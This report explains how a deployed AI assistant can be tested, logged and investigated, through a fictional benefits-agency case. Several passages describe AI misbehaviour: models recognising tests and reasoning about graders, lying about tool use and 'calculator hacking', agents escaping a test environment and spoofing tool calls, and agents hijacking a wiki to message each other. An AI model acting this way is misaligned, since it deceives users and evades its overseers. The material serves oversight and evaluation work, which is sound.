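Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to test models on several versions of simple questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four related items. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but on average got every version right in only 85.6 per cent of families. Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time on unrelated questions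 will get four in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results have limited bearing on an assistant that only reads text.

### Questions the model has already seen

A language model's training text may include published tests and their answers, a problem called contamination. A model that has learned the benefits rules should do well on a test. But if it has memorised the answers to particular questions, its score can overstate how well it will answer the different questions that claimants ask. If a fifth of the agency's questions have leaked and the assistant has memorised all their answers, the measured failure rate will be only four-fifths of the rate on new questions. If all of them have leaked, the test may show no failures whatever the true rate. An agent with web access can also look up the answers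 during the test.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private, and the models have no internet access while they answer. Publishing only part of a test also helps detect contamination. If the public and private questions are equally hard and a model does much better on the public ones, it has probably seen them.

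In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme of hidden tests (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on these tasks in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty, and to expand in four phases from three tests to hundreds.

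The programme is still very small. Its three initial tasks all involve images: measurements from quantum devices, pictures of regions of the human genome, and video frames that may show a public safety event. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists a single example model in its first published results. On the genome task, the average of the model's false alarm and miss rates was 56 per cent (95 per cent interval: 55 to 57 per cent), compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. These results demonstrate the procedure but do not measure how much contamination inflates scores on public tests.

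A hidden test can still differ from real use. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the programme's tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", so the benefits agency would need a test based on its own enquiries. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply to provide data for the programme, but in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret from the company whose model is being tested, because an agency that sends them to a rented model over the internet reveals them to the provider. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for private models more trustworthy. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces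 research with a nonprofit software developer on tests that keep the data, the model or the questions confidential.

### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it which ones were tests. They also used a monitoring program to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for what researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might reward.

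The tests included some for scheming, where a model secretly works against its overseers, and for reward hacking, where it gets a high score without doing the task properly. SWE-Bench tests coding and AIME tests mathematics. The simulated conversations come from OpenAI's method for forecasting misbehaviour, described below.

| Source of the conversations | Model calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
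|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 per cent | 0.018 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 per cent | 0.007 per cent | 0.076 per cent |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 per cent | 26.80 per cent | 61.87 per cent |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100 per cent | 1.20 per cent | 76.03 per cent |
| SWE-Bench | 100 per cent | 0 | 29.06 per cent |
| AIME | 99.93 per cent | 0 | 1.46 per cent |

The model could identify almost every test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It mentioned being in an alignment test much less often. The figure of 26.80 per cent also depends heavily on one of the 15 scheming tests, which was about sabotaging safety evaluations. That test supplied more than half the samples and had a rate of 43.68 per cent. The rate was zero in eight of the other 14 tests.

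It is harder to show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The monitoring program rated how much reasoning about oversight had affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. The averages were higher in the tests mainly because such reasoning was much more common there. But these ratings are one program's interpretation of another's reasoning. Comparing a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test would give stronger evidence.

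A model's recognising that it is being tested is a greater concern for behaviour it could hold back, such as deceiving a user, than for gaps in its knowledge. If an assistant has the wrong deadline for benefits appeals, recognising the test will not correct that error.

### Forecasting from past conversations

One way to make a test realistic is to reuse what people have already asked. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. It has six steps:

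1. The developer removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model and picks users' messages from them at random.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate model, which the developer is thinking of releasing, writes a new reply.
4. A program searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any important ones to its list and fixes the grading instructions for each kind.
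5. An automated grader, in this case another language model, checks the new replies. The share it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The conversations dated from August 2025 to March 2026 and came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech and lying about tool use.

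The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts. After seeing the real rates, the team corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

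The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The team compared its forecasts with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

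The size of the error varied widely. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
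| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 15 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of about 1.5. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5, with 13 of the 20 within a factor of two. On the statistical measure the team had registered, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds but was no better on average. It was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most, but an overseer cannot know in advance which they will be. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating each rate precisely.

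The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

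Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these deployments. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. Finding one fairly common fault in retrospect is limited evidence that the search would find others.

The benefits agency could use the same method when its provider offers a new model. It has 300,000 real enquiries a month to replay, and its tolerance of 10 serious errors per 100,000 is within the range of rates that OpenAI forecast. But it should leave a margin in case the forecast is too low. If the forecast is 20 serious errors a month and the real rate is 1.5 times as high, the agency will just meet its limit of 30. If the forecast is as far off as the one for calculator hacking, there would be more than 400 serious errors a month.

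### Public conversations and agents

Outside evaluators often have no access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. Across the three newer models, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

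Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. WildChat contains conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files, changing them and sending requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, but the agent will behave differently if the developer blocks its tools.

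To solve this, the team had another language model imitate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model was then asked to pick the real run from a pair. It picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

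Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour. The team also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but did not compare them with the real ones.

### Where a forecast can go wrong

Past users may not resemble future ones. If Parliament changes the rules on housing support, claimants will ask about the change next month, and a replay of last month's enquiries will not include those questions. People also give harder tasks to a more capable model. In the ChatGPT data, misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during this time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which helps with gradual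 changes but not sudden ones.

A realistic sample can also miss rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so developers still need to search for such failures with difficult or adversarial prompts.

Errors by the grader are harder to notice, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate after release. Suppose the benefits assistant makes 30 serious errors a month. The grader catches them all but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, which adds about 30 false reports. It will then report about 60 errors a month in both the replay and real use, so the forecast will appear accurate even though the true rate is half as high. The agency therefore needs qualified staff to check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it passed as harmless. The grader also relies on the model's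 written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and may miss them if future models reveal less of their reasoning in writing.

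## Logs and the reconstruction of a single case

A test result gives the benefits agency a failure rate, but it cannot explain a particular answer. Suppose the man who was told he had three months to appeal, when he had only one, appeals too late. He will want to know how he was given the wrong deadline, and the agency will have to look in its log.

ISO/IEC's draft standard on logging defines a log entry as a discrete, identifiable unit of information about a specific event, condition, input, output or decision. An entry typically includes the time, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, and the data itself. One enquiry to the assistant produces several entries, which together form the record of the case.

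### The record of one enquiry

A full record of the man's enquiry might look like this. The details are fictional.

| Part of the record | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | 20418-C |
| Time | Question received 6 October 2026, 09:14:02; reply sent 09:14:05 |
| System version | Assistant release 4.2; model requested: "Large"; model used: "Large, 15 September 2026"; temperature 0.3 |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 31 |
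| Input | "My decision letter came on Friday. How long have I got to appeal?" |
| Retrieved documents | "Appealing a decision", version of 12 March 2025 |
| Tool calls | Guidance search for "time limit appeal decision"; three results, first one used |
| Output | "You have three months from the date on your letter." |
| Automatic checks | Offensive language: passed. Link to official guidance: passed |
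| Human review or override | None |

Both automatic checks passed the wrong reply because neither compared the deadline with the current rules. Suppose the time limit fell from three months to one on 1 September, and the agency published a new guidance page that day. An investigator who knows this can see that the assistant was still using the old page five weeks later. The likely cause is an outdated copy of the guidance in the search software, rather than a chance error by the model. The agency can then search the log for other answers based on the old page and warn any recipients it can reach.

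This depends on small details. If the log gave only the page's title, the investigator would open today's version, find the right deadline, and perhaps conclude that the model had made up the three months. A model's name can mislead in the same way, because a general name such as "Large" may refer to different versions over time. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with separate fields for the model the software requested and the one it used.

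### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, a class that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk, or to a substantial modification of it
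- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant, so two providers could keep different logs and both comply.

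Kainan and Hershman explain that Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports that Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for deployers.

At 300,000 enquiries a month, six months of logs would cover 1.8 million enquiries. If the assistant only just met the agency's tolerance, about 180 of them would involve a serious error. But the man may not learn that his appeal was late until a hearing seven months after his enquiry, and the agency could have deleted the record by then. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an assistant that gives general advice without assessing anyone's eligibility may not count as high-risk.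 The agency could still base its own rules on these duties.

### Two draft standards

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log events in any AI system. It groups the triggers for logging into three kinds:

- Operation: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring: a program detects an attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, or drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in how well the outputs fit them.
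- Human oversight: a person intervenes or carries out an audit.

Only the first kind of trigger produced entries about the man's enquiry. No monitoring program detected a problem, and nobody intervened.

The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. The provider must explain its choices, justify the accuracy of any timestamps, and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

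*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps among the information to log. These help explain a crash, but they are less useful when the software works normally and gives a wrong answer, as it did for the man. The agency therefore also needs the question, the reply and the retrieved documents.

CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, links logging to the AI Act. It defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An assistant could satisfy this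 definition and still give the wrong deadline for an appeal, since answering questions about appeals is part of its purpose.

The provider must also choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the situations in which it could cause harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source. For a lost right of appeal, that could be much longer than six months.

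The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. This would cover the fault behind the man's wrong answer, since the search software failed to load the new guidance on 1 September as it should have. A log entry about the missed update could have alerted the agency before he asked his question.

Both standards were still under development in July 2026, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The international standard had reached its final draft by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), while the European draft had gone out to national standards bodies for comment only on 28 May. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if this consultation goes well, in which case any comments are addressed only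 in the next version.

Publication alone will not give the European standard legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first assesses whether a standard reflects the Act and then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The first standard for high-risk AI to reach this stage, in October 2026, was about quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

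### Reconstructing an answer and reproducing it

With a good record, an investigator can reconstruct what the man asked, which page the software found, and what the assistant replied. Asking the question again may not reproduce the answer, because the assistant's replies vary. A correct answer on the rerun is therefore no reason to doubt the man or the log. Even 100 correct answers in a row would be compatible with the assistant answering wrongly about 3 per cent of the time.

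The system may also have changed since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a rerun can depend on the model version, the settings, the documents available to the search, the state of any connected tools, and provider updates. Many deployers use a model hosted on the provider's computers. If the provider has updated or retired that model, a rerun tests a different system.

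Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed reply and the model version, settings and documents that produced it. The AI Act does not define such a mechanism. Without one, the agency usually has to rely on the provider's account of which version produced the reply.

If the original model is still available, rerunning the case can help find the cause. The investigator could ask the man's question 100 times with the old guidance page and 100 times with the new one. If the assistant answers "three months" 98 times with the old page and never with the new one, the old page explains the error. If it gives that answer about three times with either page, the cause is probably elsewhere.

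How much an investigation can establish depends on what the investigator can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a fictional case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product.

| Investigator | Available evidence | Conclusion in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The model itself, its training data and the provider's own records | High confidence that corrupted training examples caused the behaviour |
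| Firm that deployed it | Logs, instructions, retrieved documents and tool calls | Medium confidence: the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the firm's policy checks ran as configured |
| Outside regulator | Questions, replies, times and reported version numbers, plus anything the others hand over | Low confidence: the behaviour is harmful and systematic, but the cause could be the model or its inputs |

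The benefits agency is in the same position as the firm. It can trace the man's answer to an old guidance page, but if the page had been correct, the agency might have needed the provider's help.

The complete text the model received, including its instructions, the question and the retrieved passages, is usually lost after the request unless the software saves it. The model and its training data last much longer and may reveal more about the cause, but they usually stay with the provider. The agency therefore has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed framework has not yet been evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

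### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an incomplete record of how they produced the answer. The model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answer, and the text does not contain the internal calculations behind each token. A leading phrase in a question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning may also justify an answer that the model would have given anyway. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, which leaves out still more.

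The model's written reasoning is still worth logging because it can help an investigator decide where to look. If the model wrote "the guidance gives three months", the investigator knows to check the guidance. But the search software's list of retrieved documents is better evidence of which page the model received. If the reasoning refers to the new version of the page and the list contains only the old one, she should rely on the list.

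### Detecting later changes

After the man complains, somebody at the agency could change "three months" to "one month" in the log. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, even a small change gives a different one, and with a secure function, finding another text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

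In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are fictional and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, question about appeal deadline | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:05, reply: "three months" | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 09:20:41, question about housing support | b409 | 2fd6 |

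If somebody changes the reply in entry 2 to "one month", the fingerprint of that entry changes, perhaps to e85a. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b409, so the two entries no longer match. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, and the last fingerprint would no longer be 2fd6.

Somebody with full control of the log could rewrite the whole chain, so the agency should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as its auditor. If the auditor already holds 2fd6, a rewritten chain will not match it. The auditor's copy also exposes the deletion of entries at the end of the log, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain still fits together.

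A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. If the software never logged the reply, the housing question would directly follow the appeal question in the log, and the chain would still be intact. If it logged "one month" while the man's screen showed "three months", the chain would protect the false entry. Digital signatures have the same limitation. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record, but not that the record is complete or true.

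Numbering the log entries helps expose deletions, because a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence. But it doesn't reveal events that were never logged. To find those, the agency needs a separate source, such as the web server's count of replies, the provider's bill for use of the model, or a screenshot from the man.

### Agents that work across several systems

A case is harder to reconstruct when an AI agent acts in several systems. If the agency allows its assistant to book appointments and change addresses, one request may leave entries in the chat software, the calendar and the claims database. An investigator has to work out which entries belong together, and timestamps may not help much if the systems' clocks differ or many people use the service at once.

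Guda and colleagues worked with agents that carried out identity checks for a US consumer credit product. The logs contained the agents' tool calls, but the team could not match them to the decisions on individual applicants. They changed the interface of each tool so that every call made for a case carried the same case identifier. An auditor could then retrieve the full chain of calls for a case from its identifier alone.

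They also found that an outdated policy had remained in the agents' document store, so the agents asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. This is the same kind of fault as the old guidance page in the man's case. Tests in which people attacked the system did not reveal either problem. The evidence comes from a single deployment, described by consultants who worked on it, so it does not show how common such problems are.

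Their design checks the record of each case before the decision becomes final. A program retrieves all events with the case identifier and looks for gaps in the numbering, a missing policy version, or personal data that should not have reached the model. If the record is incomplete or breaks a rule, the case goes to a human reviewer. The check can therefore find a gap before the decision takes effect, whereas most organisations would discover it only during an investigation. It still relies on every action passing through the logging point.

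An agent should not be able to write to or alter its own log. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the log store and the signing key out of the agent's reach, but report no results from using this design.

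### Full records and privacy

The details that help an investigator can also expose the people who use the service. Claimants may tell the assistant about their illnesses, their debts or a violent partner. If the agency kept full records for six months, it would hold 1.8 million enquiries, and a leak could do great harm.

Removing personal details reduces this risk, but it can make a record useless. A claimant's entitlement may depend on her age, her income and whether she lives alone. If the agency deletes those facts, nobody can tell whether the assistant gave her the right answer. It is usually safer to replace names and reference numbers with codes, store separately the list that links codes to people, and keep the facts that affect the answer. Even then, an unusual combination of facts may identify somebody.

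Guda and colleagues removed or replaced personal details before any data reached the model. Software extracted the necessary fields from each customer's documents, and the list that linked codes to identities stayed inside the company's controlled environment. These steps also kept the details from the outside company that ran the model. But the model saw only the fields the designers had chosen, so unusual cases had to go to human reviewers. A benefits assistant that takes questions in people's own words would be harder to protect this way.

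The agency can also limit access and storage time. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft recommends long-term storage only for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes, and allows outsiders access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed. The agency might keep full records for six months, then only those linked to a complaint and a random sample of the rest, so that it can still estimate failure rates. However, if a person complains after seven months, her record may already have been deleted.

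The agency can delete a conversation without breaking the hash chain if it stores the conversation separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. The fingerprint remains after the deletion, so the chain can still be checked. For short texts, the software should add a long random value before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise somebody could try likely texts until one matched the fingerprint.

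### The proof drill

An overseer can find out whether an organisation's logs are usable by asking for the complete file on one case. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* calls this a proof drill. It proposes that organisations practise it regularly, with staff from different teams reconstructing a recent case within a fixed time. The file has to contain four things:

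1. An audit trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times.
2. A record of the system in force, including the model version, instructions, important settings, and approval for material changes.
3. The main information behind the outcome, with its sources, in a form that a reviewer can verify.
4. The person responsible for review, the checks carried out, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any important changes made afterwards.

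The sample record contains most of the first three items for the man's enquiry. But the agency would also need to find out who approved version 31 of the instructions, who was responsible for updating the guidance, and what its monitoring showed in early October. This information is probably in emails and meeting notes rather than in the assistant's log, and a drill would show whether anyone can find it.

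An opinion article in The Regulatory Review suggests 72 hours as a possible starting point for the time limit on producing the file, adjusted to the risk. The organisation can hide or summarise sensitive details as long as the reviewer can still verify the evidence. Failure to produce the file does not prove wrongdoing, but the organisation should fix the gap and repeat the drill. The article does not include a trial of the method.

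One successful drill is weak evidence that other cases can be reconstructed. Even after ten successes with randomly chosen cases, up to about a quarter of all cases could still be impossible to reconstruct, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 successes without a failure. The overseer should choose the cases herself, since the agency could otherwise pick ones with good records.

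She can also use a drill to look for omissions and false entries that a hash chain would not reveal. Before the drill, she asks the assistant some questions as an ordinary user and saves the replies. She then asks the agency for its files on those enquiries and compares them with her copies.

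## Incident records and what their counts leave out

If the man who missed his deadline complains, the agency may open an incident record. The number of such records depends on how many people notice a harm, connect it with the assistant and report it, so it is a poor measure of how often the assistant fails.

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and flaws

The old copy of the appeals guidance illustrates four terms that are easy to confuse.

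- A flaw is a fault in the system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Here it is the search software's failure to load the new page.
- A hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. It began on 1 September, when the time limit changed and claimants could start to receive the wrong one.
- A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. A woman gets the wrong deadline from the assistant, then sees the right one in her decision letter and appeals in time.
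- An incident is an event that caused harm, such as the man losing his right of appeal.

If the agency records only incidents, it will learn nothing from the woman's case, even though she received the same wrong answer as the man, possibly weeks earlier. If it adds all four together, it will count the same fault several times.

### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act and two US state laws require companies to report some incidents to the authorities.

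| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
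| AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incidents, under the same definition | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 (developers of frontier models) | Death or injury after loss of control of a model, or after theft of or tampering with it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
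| New York, RAISE Act (large frontier developers, from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

These thresholds are high. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither state law would apply to the benefits agency, which does not develop frontier models. Article 73 would apply only if the assistant counted as high-risk. Even then, one lost appeal probably would not meet the definition. The agency therefore has to set its own, lower threshold.

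The law firm Freshfields points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems and does not address the separate duty in Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, explains that the Commission has released a reporting template for that duty. OpenAI and other developers have also signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

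These definitions can be hard to apply, as an episode in 2026 showed. That spring, AI agents from OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts in two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but did not say when (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has named the provision under which the company filed the report.

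The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, does not qualify on its own, although Euronews (2026) lists it among the serious incidents that companies must report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the wiki episode is therefore hard to fit into the definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the damage to property was slight. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reaches a similar conclusion about the deadlines in the code of practice. It is also unclear whether the duties in Article 55 cover unreleased models, because they begin only when a company places a model on the market.

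A company may still have reasons to report an unclear case. Hennis notes that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Unlike the Act, the code also mentions near misses. Signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

Reports under the code go to the authorities, so the public may never see them. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, according to Fortune (2026). On 16 September the company published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI decides which cases to publish under this framework, so there may have been more than six.

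### What a useful record contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on methods from other fields that separate an unsafe act from the conditions that made it likely. In this case, the unsafe act was giving the man the wrong deadline, and one of the conditions was the outdated guidance page. If the record includes only the wrong deadline, the agency can't tell from it what to repair.

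The table shows what the agency's record of the man's case might contain.

| Item | Sample content | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | On 6 October the assistant gave a time limit of three months instead of one | Nobody can find the case in the log |
| System version | Assistant release 4.2; instructions version 31; guidance page of 12 March 2025 | Nobody can tell whether the fault is still there |
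| Harm | The agency rejected his appeal as late, and he lost several months of rent support | A lost income and a wasted afternoon count the same |
| How found | His complaint, after the rejection | The agency cannot see that its own checks missed the error |
| Cause | The search software did not load the new page, and no program compared its copy with the published one | The agency corrects one answer and leaves the fault |
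| Remedy | New page loaded; daily comparison of the two copies; other recipients warned | The same fault returns when the next rule changes |
| Exposure | In September, 240 of 300,000 replies gave the old time limit | One complaint looks like one error |

The first two items and the exposure come mostly from the log. Exposure is easy to leave out because it has no bearing on the man's claim, but an overseer may need it most. The 240 replies amount to 1 in 1,250, eight times the rate of serious errors the agency tolerates. A single complaint led the agency to all 240, though a count of complaints would have shown only one.

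### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose the agency receives six reports of serious errors in a month. The assistant answered 300,000 enquiries, so it is tempting to calculate a rate of 1 in 50,000 and conclude that the assistant is well within the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. But this is the rate of reports. To get the rate of errors, the agency has to divide by the share of errors that people report:

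error rate = number of reports / (share reported × number of uses)

| Share of serious errors reported | Serious errors in the month | Error rate | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 | 1 in 25,000 | Yes |
| A fifth | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | Just |
| A tenth | 60 | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| A hundredth | 600 | 1 in 500 | No |

The same six reports could come from an assistant well within the tolerance or one far outside it. Chance adds more uncertainty. If reports arrive independently, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number of reports is about 2 to 13 a month. Even if the agency knew that people report exactly a tenth of serious errors, the interval for the expected number of errors would be about 22 to 131 a month.

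Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. If the agency adds a "report a problem" button and reports rise from 6 to 12, the assistant may have become worse, or the button may have doubled the share of errors that people report. The count may also fall because staff stop recording incidents when managers blame them for each one.

The agency can estimate what share of errors people report if it has another way to find the same errors. Its log search found 240 people who received the old time limit in September. If three of them had complained before the agency contacted the rest, the share reported for this fault was 1.25 per cent. The share may differ for other faults because some are easier to notice. A claimant who arrives at an office that has moved will know at once that the assistant was wrong, but one who was wrongly told she has no right of appeal may never find out.

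### Public databases and crash reports

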